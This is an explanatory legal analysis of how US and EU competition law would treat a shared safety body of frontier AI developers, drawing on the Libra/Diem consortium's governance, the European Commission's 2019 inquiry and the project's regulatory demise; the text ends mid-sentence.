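# Antitrust review of a shared AI safety body: what the Libra/Diem consortium shows about joint release standards

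## What competition law asks when rivals agree on common rules

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what companies may agree on with their competitors. Its best-known targets are secret deals on price, but it covers any agreement that makes rivals compete less, even if the motive is good. It now matters to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because several of them want common safety rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on one such plan, for a body tentatively named SAFA.

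An agreement among competing AI developers on when a model is safe to release can be both a safety measure and a restraint of trade. If the agreement keeps a dangerous model off the market, customers who wanted that model lose something. American and European law have different procedures for deciding whether that loss makes the agreement illegal, but under both, much depends on exactly what the companies have agreed to do.

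### Three things a shared safety body might do

A shared safety body is an organisation that competing AI developers run or fund to share safety findings, write standards or check compliance. These activities carry quite different legal risks.

The mildest form of cooperation is exchanging evaluation results, which show what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. Sharing these results doesn't require any company to hold back a product, but results for an unreleased model reveal to competitors that it exists, roughly how capable it is, and perhaps when it will launch. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a survey of the relevant US law, that exchanging projected release dates or pricing plans can weaken competition even where the companies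 have no formal agreement. The US Justice Department has treated information exchange as a violation in its own right. It accused Agri Stats, a data service for the meat industry, of circulating sensitive data that let producers raise prices and cut output. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, cites the settlement of that case as a sign that companies need clearer guidance on what they may share.

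A release threshold is a test result or risk level at which a developer must hold a model back or add safeguards before release. When competing developers agree to follow the same threshold or release procedure, they have a joint release standard, and each gives up some freedom to decide what to sell and when. An extreme version is the coordinated pause, in which all the developers stop work on a type of model once one of them finds a dangerous capability. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks such a pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but also that a court could readily see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the things antitrust law treats most harshly.

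A shared safety body might enforce its standard against members by publishing their failures, charging penalties or expelling a company that releases too early. The members might also agree to withhold computing power or other services from an outside developer that rejects the standard. That would come close to a group boycott, an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with another firm or to shut it out. In *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), the Supreme Court recalled a simple case of a joint refusal, from 1986, in which competing dentists had agreed not to share X-rays with insurance companies. Each dentist could have refused alone, but because they refused together, an insurer could not take its business to a more cooperative one. An AI developer outside the body would be in a worse position than those insurers if the members controlled something it needed to compete at all.

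### How a US court applies Section 1

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination" or "conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A court has to establish that separate firms made an agreement and that the agreement restrains trade, then choose a test for deciding whether the restraint is unreasonable.

A company that acts alone does not break Section 1, however much its decision reduces what customers can buy. Under this rule, Felstead argues, a developer that stops training a model on its own initiative, perhaps under public pressure, runs little risk even if others do the same, because courts do not treat parallel conduct by itself as an agreement. Developers that sign a contract to pause have plainly agreed. Many cases between these two are uncertain, because an agreement need not be written, and an understanding between two competitors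 is enough. Subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 rely on the same distinction. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement to do so, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Since a 1911 case about Standard Oil, the Supreme Court has read Section 1 to outlaw only unreasonable restraints of trade. A literal ban on every restraint would cover most of commercial life, since any contract binds someone. The Court has two main ways of identifying unreasonable restraints.

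Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without proof of their effects. Courts reserve the rule for types of agreement that, in the Supreme Court's words, "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output." The usual examples are price fixing, dividing up markets and limiting output, and nearly all of them are "horizontal", meaning between competitors. The parties can't defend such an agreement by pointing to good results. Felstead cites a 2022 appeals court ruling that even considering the claimed benefits of a price-fixing scheme would have been a legal error.

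The choice of test could decide a case about a joint release standard. If the per se rule applies, the court will not consider the developers' evidence about safety. Felstead sees a considerable risk of that for a contract in which developers promise to stop research or hold back models. But courts hesitate to apply the rule to unfamiliar kinds of agreement, and an AI release standard would be one. They also make an exception for industries, such as team sports, where the product could not exist without some agreement among competitors. Developers would struggle to claim that exception, since they released frontier models for years without any joint standard.

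Other agreements fall under the rule of reason, in which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. In *American Express* the Supreme Court described it as three steps, with the burden of proof passing back and forth:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive rationale, a way in which the restraint helps competition.
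3. If the defendant succeeds in turn, the plaintiff can still show that less anticompetitive means could reasonably have achieved the same benefit.

In a case about a release threshold, the plaintiff might start with evidence that models reached customers later or that buyers had fewer to choose from. The developers might reply that common tests help customers compare products and trust them. Whether safety itself can justify a restraint is a harder question. The plaintiff could then point to a looser arrangement, such as one where the body publishes every test result and each developer makes its own release decisions.

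Many antitrust cases fail at the first step, where the plaintiff must show harm to competition. The federal government and several states failed there in their case against American Express, whose contracts stopped merchants from steering customers towards other cards. They showed that the company had raised its merchant fees, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was not enough. Because a card network serves merchants and cardholders at once, the plaintiffs had to show harm across both groups together. Meanwhile, the number of card transactions had grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013.

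A plaintiff suing a shared safety body would probably have an easier start than the plaintiffs in American Express. That case concerned "vertical" agreements, between a company and its merchant customers, and the Court requires a careful market definition before it will find that such agreements cause harm. It has been less demanding about agreements among competitors. In the dentists' case and a case about beer wholesalers who had agreed not to compete on credit terms, it found the agreements anticompetitive without a precise market definition.

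The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which sets the rules for American college sport, has had both harmless and harmful common rules. In a 1984 case, which Felstead quotes, the Supreme Court observed that colleges have to agree on such matters as the size of the field and the number of players on a team. Those rules restrain each college, but without them there would be no match to sell. Howe's *NCAA athletes win 9-0 on educational perks* describes other NCAA rules that kept colleges from offering athletes certain education-related benefits, including free laptops and paid internships after graduation. Colleges compete for athletes partly through what they offer them, so these rules suppressed competition.

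In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the NCAA's limits on benefits. The NCAA had asked for a brief, deferential review, a version of the "quick look", arguing that it was a joint venture whose members must cooperate to produce anything. The justices applied the full rule of reason instead. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*, they accepted that joint-venture status may matter for the rules of the game but denied that it automatically excuses other restraints. By the same reasoning, a shared safety body could not defend a release threshold simply by pointing out that its members need to cooperate on testing.

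### How Article 101 differs

In the EU, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that may affect trade between member states and that have restricting competition as their "object or effect". The effect on competition must be appreciable. In *AI & Antitrust*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield (2021) apply Article 101 to fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies.

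"Agreement" has a broad meaning that includes gentlemen's agreements, simple understandings and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without a binding deal instead of running the risks of competition. An agreement can breach the law even if the companies never carry it out. The text also covers decisions by associations, so competitors cannot avoid the law by having a trade body adopt a rule that they could not lawfully have agreed among themselves. Non-profit status does not exempt an association either. Hua and Belfield expect EU law to treat an association such as the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, as an "undertaking", meaning any entity that carries on an economic activity.

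A restriction "by object" is one so harmful by its nature that the authority need not prove its effects. It is the closest European equivalent of the per se rule. Hua and Belfield's examples include price fixing, limits on output, exchanges of information that reduce uncertainty about what competitors will do, and payments to a competitor to delay a product. The last two closely resemble things a shared safety body might want to do. Sharing evaluation results can reduce uncertainty about a rival's plans, and a release threshold delays products, though without any payment. If the object is unclear, the authority has to examine the agreement's actual or likely effects on the market. This "by effect" analysis takes much more work.

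An agreement that breaches Article 101(1) is still lawful if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3):

- It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress.
- Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it must be indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- It must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

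The companies have to prove all this themselves, and with some precision. Hua and Belfield list what they must show under the first condition: what the benefit is, how the agreement causes it, how likely and how large it is, and how and when it will arrive. A general statement that AI is dangerous and cooperation makes it safer would be far from enough. On indispensability, the companies must explain why they could not have achieved the same thing by acting alone. Developers can plausibly reply that a company that waits alone loses customers to one that does not, but they would need to support this separately for each restriction, such as a shared test and a shared release date.

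Hua and Belfield compare Article 101(3) to the rule of reason. The two tests involve much the same questions but assign the burden of proof differently. In an American rule-of-reason case, the plaintiff must first prove harm and, if the defendant shows a benefit, must also prove that a less restrictive alternative existed. In Europe, once the authority has established a restriction, the companies must prove that no realistic, less restrictive alternative would have achieved the same benefit. However, European companies may in principle defend even a restriction by object under Article 101(3), though they seldom succeed, whereas the American per se rule allows no such defence.

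### Who can bring a case, and how far cases get

In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, including for violations of Section 1. FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 1* lists maximum penalties of a $100 million fine for a company, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents or under their own states' laws. Private businesses and individuals bring most American antitrust suits, and can win three times the loss they prove. A friendly Justice Department would remove only part of the risk for a shared safety body, because it cannot stop a customer or an excluded rival from going to court.

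The European Commission and national competition authorities both enforce Article 101. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the rules apply to foreign companies that do business in the EU, including the leading American AI developers. Private claims can follow too, but damages are not tripled. Hua and Belfield mention a British claim against Mastercard, still pending when they wrote, for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers.

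News reports often confuse four stages of antitrust review that mean very different things. In an inquiry, officials collect information, often by sending companies a list of questions. They have not accused anyone, and many inquiries go no further. The European Commission's 2019 questions about the Libra Association, a consortium that Facebook and other companies founded to run a digital currency, were this kind of inquiry.

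A formal case begins when an authority makes an accusation that the company has to answer. In the United States, the authority normally files a complaint in court. In Europe, the Commission opens proceedings and sets out its charges in a statement of objections. The authority still has to prove its charges.

A settlement ends a case on terms that both sides accept, but the word means different things in American and European competition law. A company that settles a civil case in the United States usually changes its conduct without admitting wrongdoing. In a European cartel case, a company that settles admits the infringement in return for a lower fine, and the European Commission issues a decision against it. The Commission can also close a case by accepting binding commitments from a company, without finding that it broke the law.

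A judgment is a court's ruling on whether the conduct was legal. The Commission can decide, without going to court first, that a company has infringed Article 101, and the company can appeal to the EU courts. Only a ruling or decision of this kind establishes that an agreement was unlawful, and an appeal may reverse it.

Companies often back down long before that point. Felstead thinks most safety collaborations would survive a challenge, but that developers may still avoid them because an investigation is expensive and damages their reputation whatever the result. Companies also have less guidance since the US Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies have since asked the public what new guidance should contain.

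Companies that face the same accusation can get very different results, as the *American Express* litigation shows. In October 2010 the government sued Visa, MasterCard and American Express over similar rules that barred merchants from steering customers to other cards. Visa and MasterCard dropped their rules and left the case. American Express lost a seven-week trial but won on appeal in 2016 and in the Supreme Court in 2018, so it kept its rules after nearly eight years of litigation.

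## How the Libra Association was governed and what competition officials asked about it

Nine years later, Visa and Mastercard, which had left that case early, were among 28 organisations that planned to run a digital currency together. Facebook had led the work and announced the project with its partners on June 18, 2019. The Libra Association's *Introducing Libra* (2019) described the aim as "a simple global currency and financial infrastructure" for billions of people. Companies that competed with one another would jointly run a payment system and decide who else could help run it. European competition officials were asking questions about the plan within two months of the announcement.

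### The currency and its members

Libra was to be a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. A reserve of bank deposits, cash and short-term government securities in dollars, pounds, euros and yen would back every unit in circulation. David Marcus, the Facebook executive in charge, told a US House committee that people would use Libra like cash, to buy things or send money to relatives abroad (*Testimony of David Marcus*, 2019).

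Libra would record payments on a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain together. Some blockchains are open to anyone who wants to help run them, but Libra's was "permissioned", meaning that only selected computers, called validator nodes, could approve transactions. At first, all the validator nodes would belong to the founding members. The founders said they would start opening the network to outsiders within five years, but the Libra Association dropped that goal in a revised white paper in April 2020, so access would have stayed under its control.

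The association was a Swiss non-profit based in Geneva, set up to oversee the network, manage the reserve and recruit members. Marcus listed six payment companies among the founders: Mastercard, Mercado Pago, PayPal, PayU, Stripe and Visa. Seven more were technology companies or online marketplaces, including eBay, Lyft, Spotify, Uber and Facebook. The others were two telecoms operators, four blockchain companies, five investment organisations and four non-profit or academic bodies. The founders hoped to have about 100 members by Libra's launch.

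To join, a company had to buy at least $10 million of Libra Investment Tokens, which gave it a share of the future interest on the reserve. Associations Now (2019) put the additional cost of running a validator node at about $280,000. Most applicants also had to meet size criteria, which included a market value of at least $1 billion, a reach of 20 million people a year and a place in a third party's top-100 ranking.

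Specialist cryptocurrency firms had their own thresholds. According to The Block's *Facebook releases plan for its Libra cryptocurrency*, a hedge fund needed more than $1 billion under management, and a custodian, which stores digital assets for others, had to hold at least $100 million. Non-profits did not have to make the $10 million investment.

### How votes followed from investment

Each member would send a representative to a council, the association's governing body. In June 2019, the Libra Association (2019) proposed giving founding members one vote for every $10 million they invested, but no founding member could cast more than one vote or 1% of all votes, whichever was greater. Any votes above that cap would go to the association's board, which could lend them to non-profits and research institutions that couldn't afford to invest, provided that these bodies never held more than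 a third of all votes.

Suppose that 23 of the 24 founders other than the non-profit and academic bodies had invested $10 million each, and the last had invested $50 million. Their $280 million would have created 28 votes, five of them earned by the biggest investor. Because 1% of 28 is less than one, the cap would have left that investor with a single vote. If the board had lent the other four votes to the four non-profit and academic bodies, all 28 members would have had one vote each. The biggest investor would have supplied 18% of the money and held less than 4% of the votes. It would still have received its full share of the financial return, because the cap applied only to voting.

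The most important decisions, such as changing the admission criteria or removing a founding member that no longer met them, needed two thirds of all votes, or 19 out of 28 in this example. The six payment companies would have needed four allies to block such a decision. Ordinary decisions needed only half of the members taking part in the vote, as long as members with two thirds of all votes were represented at the meeting. With 19 members present, ten could have approved the budget or appointed the managing director.

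At their first formal meeting, held in Geneva on October 14, 2019, the members replaced these rules with a simpler system. The Libra Association's *Inaugural meeting minutes* (2019) record that members had one vote each, regardless of how much each had invested. Admitting or expelling a member required a two-thirds majority, and members could not vote on matters in which they had a conflicting financial interest. Only 21 of the 28 founders signed up. Visa, eBay and others had already pulled out, as Fortune (2019) reported, and PayU was the only one of the six payment companies that remained.

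### Facebook and Calibra

Facebook had no more formal power than anyone else in the association, but it had more influence. Marcus assured Congress that the company would have "only one vote" and would not control the association. But Facebook's engineers had led the creation of the blockchain, and the company expected to keep a leadership role until the end of 2019. Marcus also took one of the five seats on the first board. Lashinsky (2019) observed that two of the association's three named staff members had worked with him at PayPal, and that the association's member was technically Calibra, Facebook's new subsidiary, rather than Facebook itself.

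Calibra was building a digital wallet, an app for holding and sending Libra. It planned to offer the wallet as a separate app and inside Messenger and WhatsApp, which Facebook owned. Other companies could build competing wallets on the same network. Marcus did not expect Calibra to make money at first, but he thought Facebook would gain advertising revenue as businesses and customers used its apps more. Calibra promised not to share customers' account or financial data with Facebook without their consent, except in limited cases, such as preventing fraud.

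### Which features mattered to competition law

Several members were direct competitors. Visa and Mastercard both run card networks, PayPal and Stripe both process online payments, and Uber and Lyft compete for the same passengers. A venture among competitors is not illegal in itself, but Article 101 would have applied to the council's rules as decisions by an association.

The council also controlled admission. If Libra had become a common way to pay, a payment company that wasn't a member would have needed its competitors' approval to become a validator and share in the rewards. A young company with a good product but a market value of only $100 million would have had trouble qualifying. But a company did not have to be a member to build a wallet or other service on the network, so refusing it membership would not necessarily have kept it out of the market.

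Members might also have learned a good deal about one another's business. The association planned to pay founding members for increasing the use of Libra, and its staff could audit their records as part of that scheme. Such records could show how quickly a competitor was gaining customers, and the June proposal did not specify which members could see them. A shared safety body that checks its members' test results would have a similar problem.

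### The European Commission's questionnaire

In August 2019 the European Commission sent questionnaires about Libra to the association's 28 members. Bloomberg saw the document and broke the story on August 20. According to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook’s Libra Currency Gets European Union Antitrust Scrutiny* (2019), the Commission wrote that it was "currently investigating potential anti-competitive behavior" related to the association. The full Bloomberg report, which TechCentral republished, describes these concerns:

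- The payment system might unfairly shut out rivals.
- The information that participants exchanged, and their use of consumer data, might restrict competition.
- The association's governance and membership needed examination.
- Facebook might integrate Libra-based applications into WhatsApp and Messenger.

Reuters, which also saw an EU document, reported that the Commission wanted to know the conditions for membership, how Libra products would fit into Instagram as well as the messaging apps, and who would own the consumer data. The Express Tribune carried the report.

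The questionnaire was an early step to gather information, so the word "investigating" overstates how far the inquiry had progressed. Bloomberg described the questionnaire as a standard part of an early-stage EU inquiry. People close to the matter told the Financial Times much the same, according to IAPP's *EU regulators launch investigation into Libra cryptocurrency*.

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed the inquiry later that month. White and Buttler (2019) report in *Facebook's Libra Rouses EU Antitrust Interest, Vestager Says* that officials were also considering whether Libra would impose unfair limits on its own participants, a separate concern from the exclusion of outsiders. Members that had to follow the council's rules might have competed less freely with each other or with Libra itself.

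Vestager acknowledged that the Commission was asking about "something that doesn't yet exist" in an interview that TechCentral reported in October 2019. She said it wanted to know early whether there would be a problem. She worried that Libra could create a separate economy and disadvantage people who did not use it. CoinDesk (2019) reports that she had also asked whether users of the currency would get "a special advantage". She also thought that central banks might turn out to be more interested in Libra than competition officials were.

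The Commission sent Facebook and the association another list of questions that autumn, about financial stability, money laundering and data privacy. According to Competition Policy International, these were not part of a competition case. Those subjects had dominated the official response from the start. Bloomberg's (2019) timeline of the project's first two months has twelve entries after the launch announcement, and only the last, about the earlier questionnaire, concerns competition.

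### Whether a formal case followed

No formal competition case against the Libra Association or the later Diem Association has come to light, in the EU, the United States or elsewhere. The evidence that there was no case is strongest for the EU. *Statement by Margrethe Vestager*, given to a US House subcommittee in mid-2020, describes the Commission's recent and ongoing cases on digital platforms. It covers three decisions against Google and open investigations of Amazon and Apple, but does not mention Libra. The Commission could have dropped its inquiry without announcing it, since it does not have to issue a decision when it has not opened formal proceedings.

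The European Commission opened a formal case against Facebook on June 4, 2021, but it was not about Libra. According to the Commission's press release, *Antitrust* (2021), the case concerned Facebook's use of advertisers' data and its classified ads service, Marketplace. It went through stages that the Libra inquiry never reached. The Commission sent its statement of objections in December 2022, the company replied in June 2023, and the Commission fined it in November 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission fines Meta €797.72 million over abusive practices benefitting Facebook Marketplace* (2024).

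A group that writes common rules for payments can face formal proceedings. In September 2011, for example, the Commission opened an investigation of the European Payments Council (EPC), which was developing standards for online payments. The Commission feared that the standards would exclude new companies that had no link to a bank. According to CMS's *EC* (2013), a law firm's note on the case, the Commission closed the investigation after the EPC stopped work on the standards and the payment company Sofort withdrew its complaint. The Commission had not established an infringement. It had a similar concern about exclusion with Libra but did not open a case.

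There is less public evidence of antitrust scrutiny in the United States. Congress held hearings on Libra, but the committee that heard Marcus testify in July 2019 was responsible for financial services. That August, the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law as well as antitrust law, joined foreign authorities in a statement about Libra and privacy. None of this amounts to an antitrust case, although the agencies may have made inquiries that they kept confidential.

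### The legal arguments for and against an infringement

Thibault Schrepel, then a law professor at Utrecht University, published an early academic analysis, *Libra* (2020), in the Michigan Law Review's online edition. He worked from public documents and described possible violations without concluding that any had taken place. He thought the design created risks of collusion among the members and abuse of market power.

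The Libra Association's members remained separate companies, so their joint decisions could amount to a cartel if they harmed trade. Schrepel questioned the association's planned payments to members for promoting Libra, and any side agreements members might reach. A small group of validators who knew one another's identities would also approve every transaction, so they could collude to keep the fees for themselves and exclude everyone else. Schrepel thought this could count as dividing up a market. The risk is much lower on a blockchain that picks its validators at random and hides their identities.

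The design left these possibilities open, but the association never ran a live payment network, so there were no fees to divide, and Schrepel cited no evidence that members had made side agreements. Ledger Insights' *Will Libra be template for antitrust actions against permissioned blockchain networks?* pointed out that some of the same concerns could apply to other permissioned networks. If joint control by competitors were enough to prove an infringement, many ordinary industry projects would be illegal.

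Schrepel's second group of risks falls mainly under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which deals with monopolisation, and Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids abuse of a dominant position. Calibra was to be the only wallet inside Facebook's messaging apps, and Facebook's services then had 2.7 billion users. Schrepel expected antitrust agencies to step in if Facebook automatically opened a Calibra account for each of them, on the grounds of tying, which means using one product to push customers into another. This is one of his more convincing points, because the Commission later found in the Marketplace case that Meta, formerly Facebook, dominated personal social networking and had unlawfully tied its classified ads service to its social network.

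A complaint about Calibra's exclusive place in Facebook's apps would have been harder to win. Schrepel thought courts would punish Facebook for excluding other wallets only if they considered its platform an "essential facility", one that competitors need to be able to use to compete. He expected a long argument over whether it was one.

He also considered whether the association could lawfully reject an applicant or expel a member. Doing so could be unlawful if the decision had no objective justification and companies needed membership to operate in the market. The second condition would have been difficult to prove for Libra, since the currency had no users and there were many other ways to pay. It could be easier to prove against a shared safety body if large customers bought only from its members. A developer that could sell its models just as well without joining would have a much weaker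 complaint.

Despite these risks, Schrepel criticized the Commission for acting so soon. He argued that permissioned blockchains are not anticompetitive in themselves and can benefit consumers, as closed systems such as Apple's iOS do. Nobody could measure Libra's market power before it launched. In his view, competition agencies exist to correct market failures, and there was no market yet. If they intervened while a product was still being designed, they might block something that would have helped consumers.

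This objection applies more strongly to some of the legal theories than to others. Libra could hardly have abused a dominant position in payments before anyone had used it. But an agreement can breach Article 101 before the parties carry it out, and the founders had already published their proposed rules on membership, votes and rewards. The Commission had good reason to ask about those rules in 2019, even if it could not yet measure their effects, and asking early left the members time to change them.

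Schrepel also doubted that public authorities could judge Libra impartially, because it would compete with national currencies whatever its founders said. He worried that early questions from authorities might scare off a new competitor and protect the existing financial system. Vestager's remark about central banks does suggest that officials were concerned about more than competition. But it is not evidence that the competition questions were a pretext, and the Commission had asked similar questions about the banks' own payment standards eight years earlier.

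## Why the Libra and Diem project ended

The European Commission asked questions about Libra but never opened a formal case, and the project failed anyway. In January 2022 the Diem Association sold its technology and prepared to close without having launched a currency. If antitrust scrutiny had been a major cause, some of the companies that left, the officials who objected or the people who ran the project would probably have mentioned it. They explained themselves at length, and nearly everything they said was about financial regulation or Facebook's own record.

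### Opposition in Washington

In the spring of 2019, before the public had heard of the plan, Marcus described an early design to Steven Mnuchin, the US Treasury Secretary. Mnuchin answered, "I hate everything about this," according to a person familiar with the conversation cited in *Why Facebook's Libra hangs in limbo* (Hackett, 2019). On July 10, three weeks after the launch announcement, Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised concerns more diplomatically before a House committee. Bloomberg lists them as privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability.

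The Senate Banking Committee questioned Marcus on July 16. The hearing record, *Examining Facebook's Proposed Digital Currency and Data Privacy Considerations* (2019), begins with the chairman, Mike Crapo, summarizing others' objections to Libra. Mnuchin feared that money launderers and terrorist financiers would misuse it. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, had said that a successful Libra would be "systemically important", meaning that its failure could damage the wider financial system, and would have to meet the highest regulatory standards. Crapo himself called the project's stated goals commendable.

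Marcus promised the senators, and a House committee the next day, that Facebook would not offer Libra until it had fully addressed regulators' concerns and received the appropriate approvals. He may have had no other politically possible answer. But the promise meant that officials could stop the project by withholding approval, without proving that it broke any law.

Some members of Congress were also worried about corporate power. Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, accused Facebook of wanting to run its own for-profit version of the Federal Reserve. Maxine Waters, who chaired the House hearing, said that Facebook and its partners would gain "immense economic power" that could destabilise currencies and governments. She had already asked Facebook to stop work on Libra (House Financial Services Committee, 2020) and was putting forward a draft bill, the Keep Big Tech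 Out of Finance Act, to bar large platform companies from becoming financial institutions or creating currencies. Patrick McHenry, the House committee's senior Republican, objected to banning a proposal before Congress understood it.

Gary Gensler, then a professor at MIT, told the House committee that the bill was one way to promote competition and reduce the risks of big technology companies' ties to finance, according to *House Financial Services Committee Considers Implications of Libra*, a summary of the hearing. His competition argument had little to do with antitrust enforcement. The bill would have kept Facebook out of finance whatever its conduct, while an antitrust case would have required the government to show that Facebook or the association had done something unlawful. The bill never became law, though part of the idea came back two years later.

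### The payment companies leave

PayPal left the Libra Association on October 4, 2019, partly in reaction to regulatory pressure, according to Hackett. Four days later, Senators Sherrod Brown and Brian Schatz, both Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the chief executives of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe.

In a letter, Senators Schatz and Brown urged payments providers to be careful until Facebook had explained how it would stop Libra from financing crime and terrorism, destabilising the financial system, interfering with monetary policy or exposing consumers to new risks (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Schatz, Brown Warn Payments Providers Of Risks With Libra Association*). They also pointed to Facebook's record on privacy, disinformation and child abuse material, but made no argument about antitrust.

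Their most effective point was probably the warning that a company taking on Libra's risks could expect close attention from regulators to "all payment activities", not only those connected with Libra. Visa and Mastercard made their money from ordinary payments, while Libra was an experiment with no customers. Even a small risk to their main business could outweigh whatever they hoped to gain from Libra.

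All three companies left on October 11, as did eBay. A person familiar with the bookings told Hackett that they had booked rooms at the Geneva hotel where the members were to meet three days later, so they seem to have changed their minds late. The letter probably hastened their exit, but it cannot have been the only cause, because PayPal had left before the senators wrote it. CoinDesk's *Visa, Mastercard, eBay, Stripe Follow PayPal in Quitting Facebook's Libra Project* (2019) also reports the departures of Mercado Pago and, on October 14, Booking Holdings, the seventh company to leave.

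Companies gave polite but not very informative statements as they left. *Facebook's Libra Coalition Craters* (Roberts and Hackett, 2019) collects several of them. Visa said its final decision would depend partly on whether the association could satisfy "all requisite regulatory expectations". Stripe remained open to working with Libra later, and eBay said it wanted to focus on its own payment service. But CoinDesk relays a Financial Times report that eBay and Stripe had cited political pressure.

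Ajay Banga, Mastercard's chief executive, gave more candid reasons for leaving Libra in a February 2020 interview with the Financial Times. He did not understand how Libra would make money and had doubts about Facebook's handling of data, according to The Block's *Mastercard CEO reveals why the payments giant quit Libra* (2020). The Next Web's *MasterCard CEO on Facebook's Libra* (2020) reports that he also doubted whether key members were fully committed to obeying local law, particularly on money laundering and data. According to Ledger Insights' *Mastercard CEO clarifies controversial reasons for Libra withdrawal*, these members gave assurances in conversation but were reluctant to put them in writing.

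One of Banga's complaints overlaps with the competition questions. He disliked that Facebook combined a supposedly charitable project with Calibra, its proprietary wallet, and the Commission had asked how Facebook would build Libra into its messaging apps. But Banga presented his complaint as a reason to distrust Facebook's motives, and did not suggest that Mastercard's membership might be illegal.

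Marcus told Hackett that leaving had been the right choice for the payment companies, given the pressure on them. He pointed out that they could still add Libra to their networks, or rejoin, if regulators approved it. Their departure hurt the project by removing most of its experience in running regulated payment systems, but did not end it. Membership fell to 20 when Vodafone left in January 2020, but had grown to 26 by May 2021.

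### What the G7 and the EU demanded

The financial authorities of the G7, a group of seven large economies, published their Working Group on Stablecoins' report, *Investigating the impact of global stablecoins*, on October 18, 2019. The report listed nine kinds of risk that any stablecoin might pose, from money laundering to tax evasion, and four more, including risks to "fair competition", that would arise if one spread worldwide. The G7 said that no global stablecoin should start operating until its developers had adequately dealt with all of these risks.

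Monetary policy was a larger worry. A central bank influences an economy by changing the interest rate on its own currency. If households kept much of their savings in Libra, whose return would depend on several foreign currencies, a change in the local interest rate would affect less of their money. The problem would be greatest in countries with unstable currencies, where people would have the strongest reason to switch. Bruno Le Maire, the French economy minister, raised a related concern when he called Libra a threat to national sovereignty.

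The danger to financial stability came from the reserve. If holders lost confidence in the coin, they might all try to redeem it at once. The issuer would then have to sell reserve assets quickly at low prices, which could deepen the panic and spread losses to other institutions. Even without a panic, people might move savings out of bank accounts and into the coin, leaving banks dependent on less reliable funding.

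The G7 report discusses competition in less than a page. It acknowledges that a new payment system might benefit consumers by challenging established financial companies. But it also notes that a stablecoin could come to dominate its market, because each new user makes the system more useful to the others, and that the owners of its proprietary network could then use their control to keep rivals out. The report leaves that problem mainly to competition authorities.

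On December 5, 2019, the Council of the EU and the European Commission adopted the *Joint Council and Commission statement on "stablecoins"* (Council of the EU, 2019). Like the G7, they ruled out any launch in the EU until the risks had been "adequately identified and addressed". They also complained that some recent global projects had not provided enough information to show which existing EU rules applied to them. Fair competition appears again, at the end of a long list. If it had been the only item, the Commission could have pursued it under Article 101 without a new policy on stablecoins.

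### From a world currency to a dollar coin

The Libra Association gave up its most ambitious ideas in April 2020, when its revised white paper proposed separate coins for individual currencies, such as the dollar and the euro, and reduced the original multi-currency Libra to a combination of them. A dollar coin would weaken American monetary policy much less than a new unit of account would. The association also applied to FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, for a payment system licence.

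The association's decision in the white paper to keep the network permanently closed to outside validators is good evidence that it was more concerned with satisfying bank regulators than with avoiding an antitrust case. Bank regulators tend to prefer a network with known operators whom they can hold responsible. Permanent control over entry by a group of established companies would have given a competition authority reason to ask more questions.

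In its next retreat, the Diem Association announced on May 12, 2021, that it would withdraw the Swiss application and move its main operations to the United States (*Diem Announces Partnership with Silvergate and Strategic Shift to the United States*, 2021). Silvergate Bank, a California state-chartered bank and Federal Reserve member, would issue a dollar coin called Diem USD and manage its reserve. An American subsidiary, Diem Networks US, would run the payment network and register with the Treasury as a money services business.

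The Diem Association said that it no longer needed a Swiss licence under the new model. FINMA had not rejected its application. The change made the project depend much more on a small number of American officials, because a bank had to issue the coin and that bank answered to the Federal Reserve.

Diem was still politically tied to Facebook, which planned to offer the coin in its wallet, by then called Novi. In October 2021, five Democratic senators asked Mark Zuckerberg to shut down Diem and Novi, according to The Block's *Diem Association confirms sale of crypto payment network to Silvergate*.

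### The stablecoin report of November 2021

On November 1, 2021, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets and two banking agencies published a report with recommendations on stablecoins. The group consists of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and two market regulators. Gensler was a member because he was by then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The accompanying press release, the U.S. Treasury's *President's Working Group on Financial Markets Releases Report and Recommendations on Stablecoins* (2021), lists runs, disruption of payments and "concentration of economic power" as the main concerns.

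The U.S. Treasury's *Interagency Report on Stablecoins* warned that a stablecoin could grow very fast if it began with an existing customer base and access to those customers' data. If an issuer or wallet provider then combined with a commercial company, the company might get easier access to credit or use payment data to market its products and restrict access to them, which could harm competition in other parts of the economy. The report added that a widely used stablecoin could also have anti-competitive effects if users found it costly or difficult to switch to another way of paying.

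The regulators asked Congress for new laws to deal with these problems:

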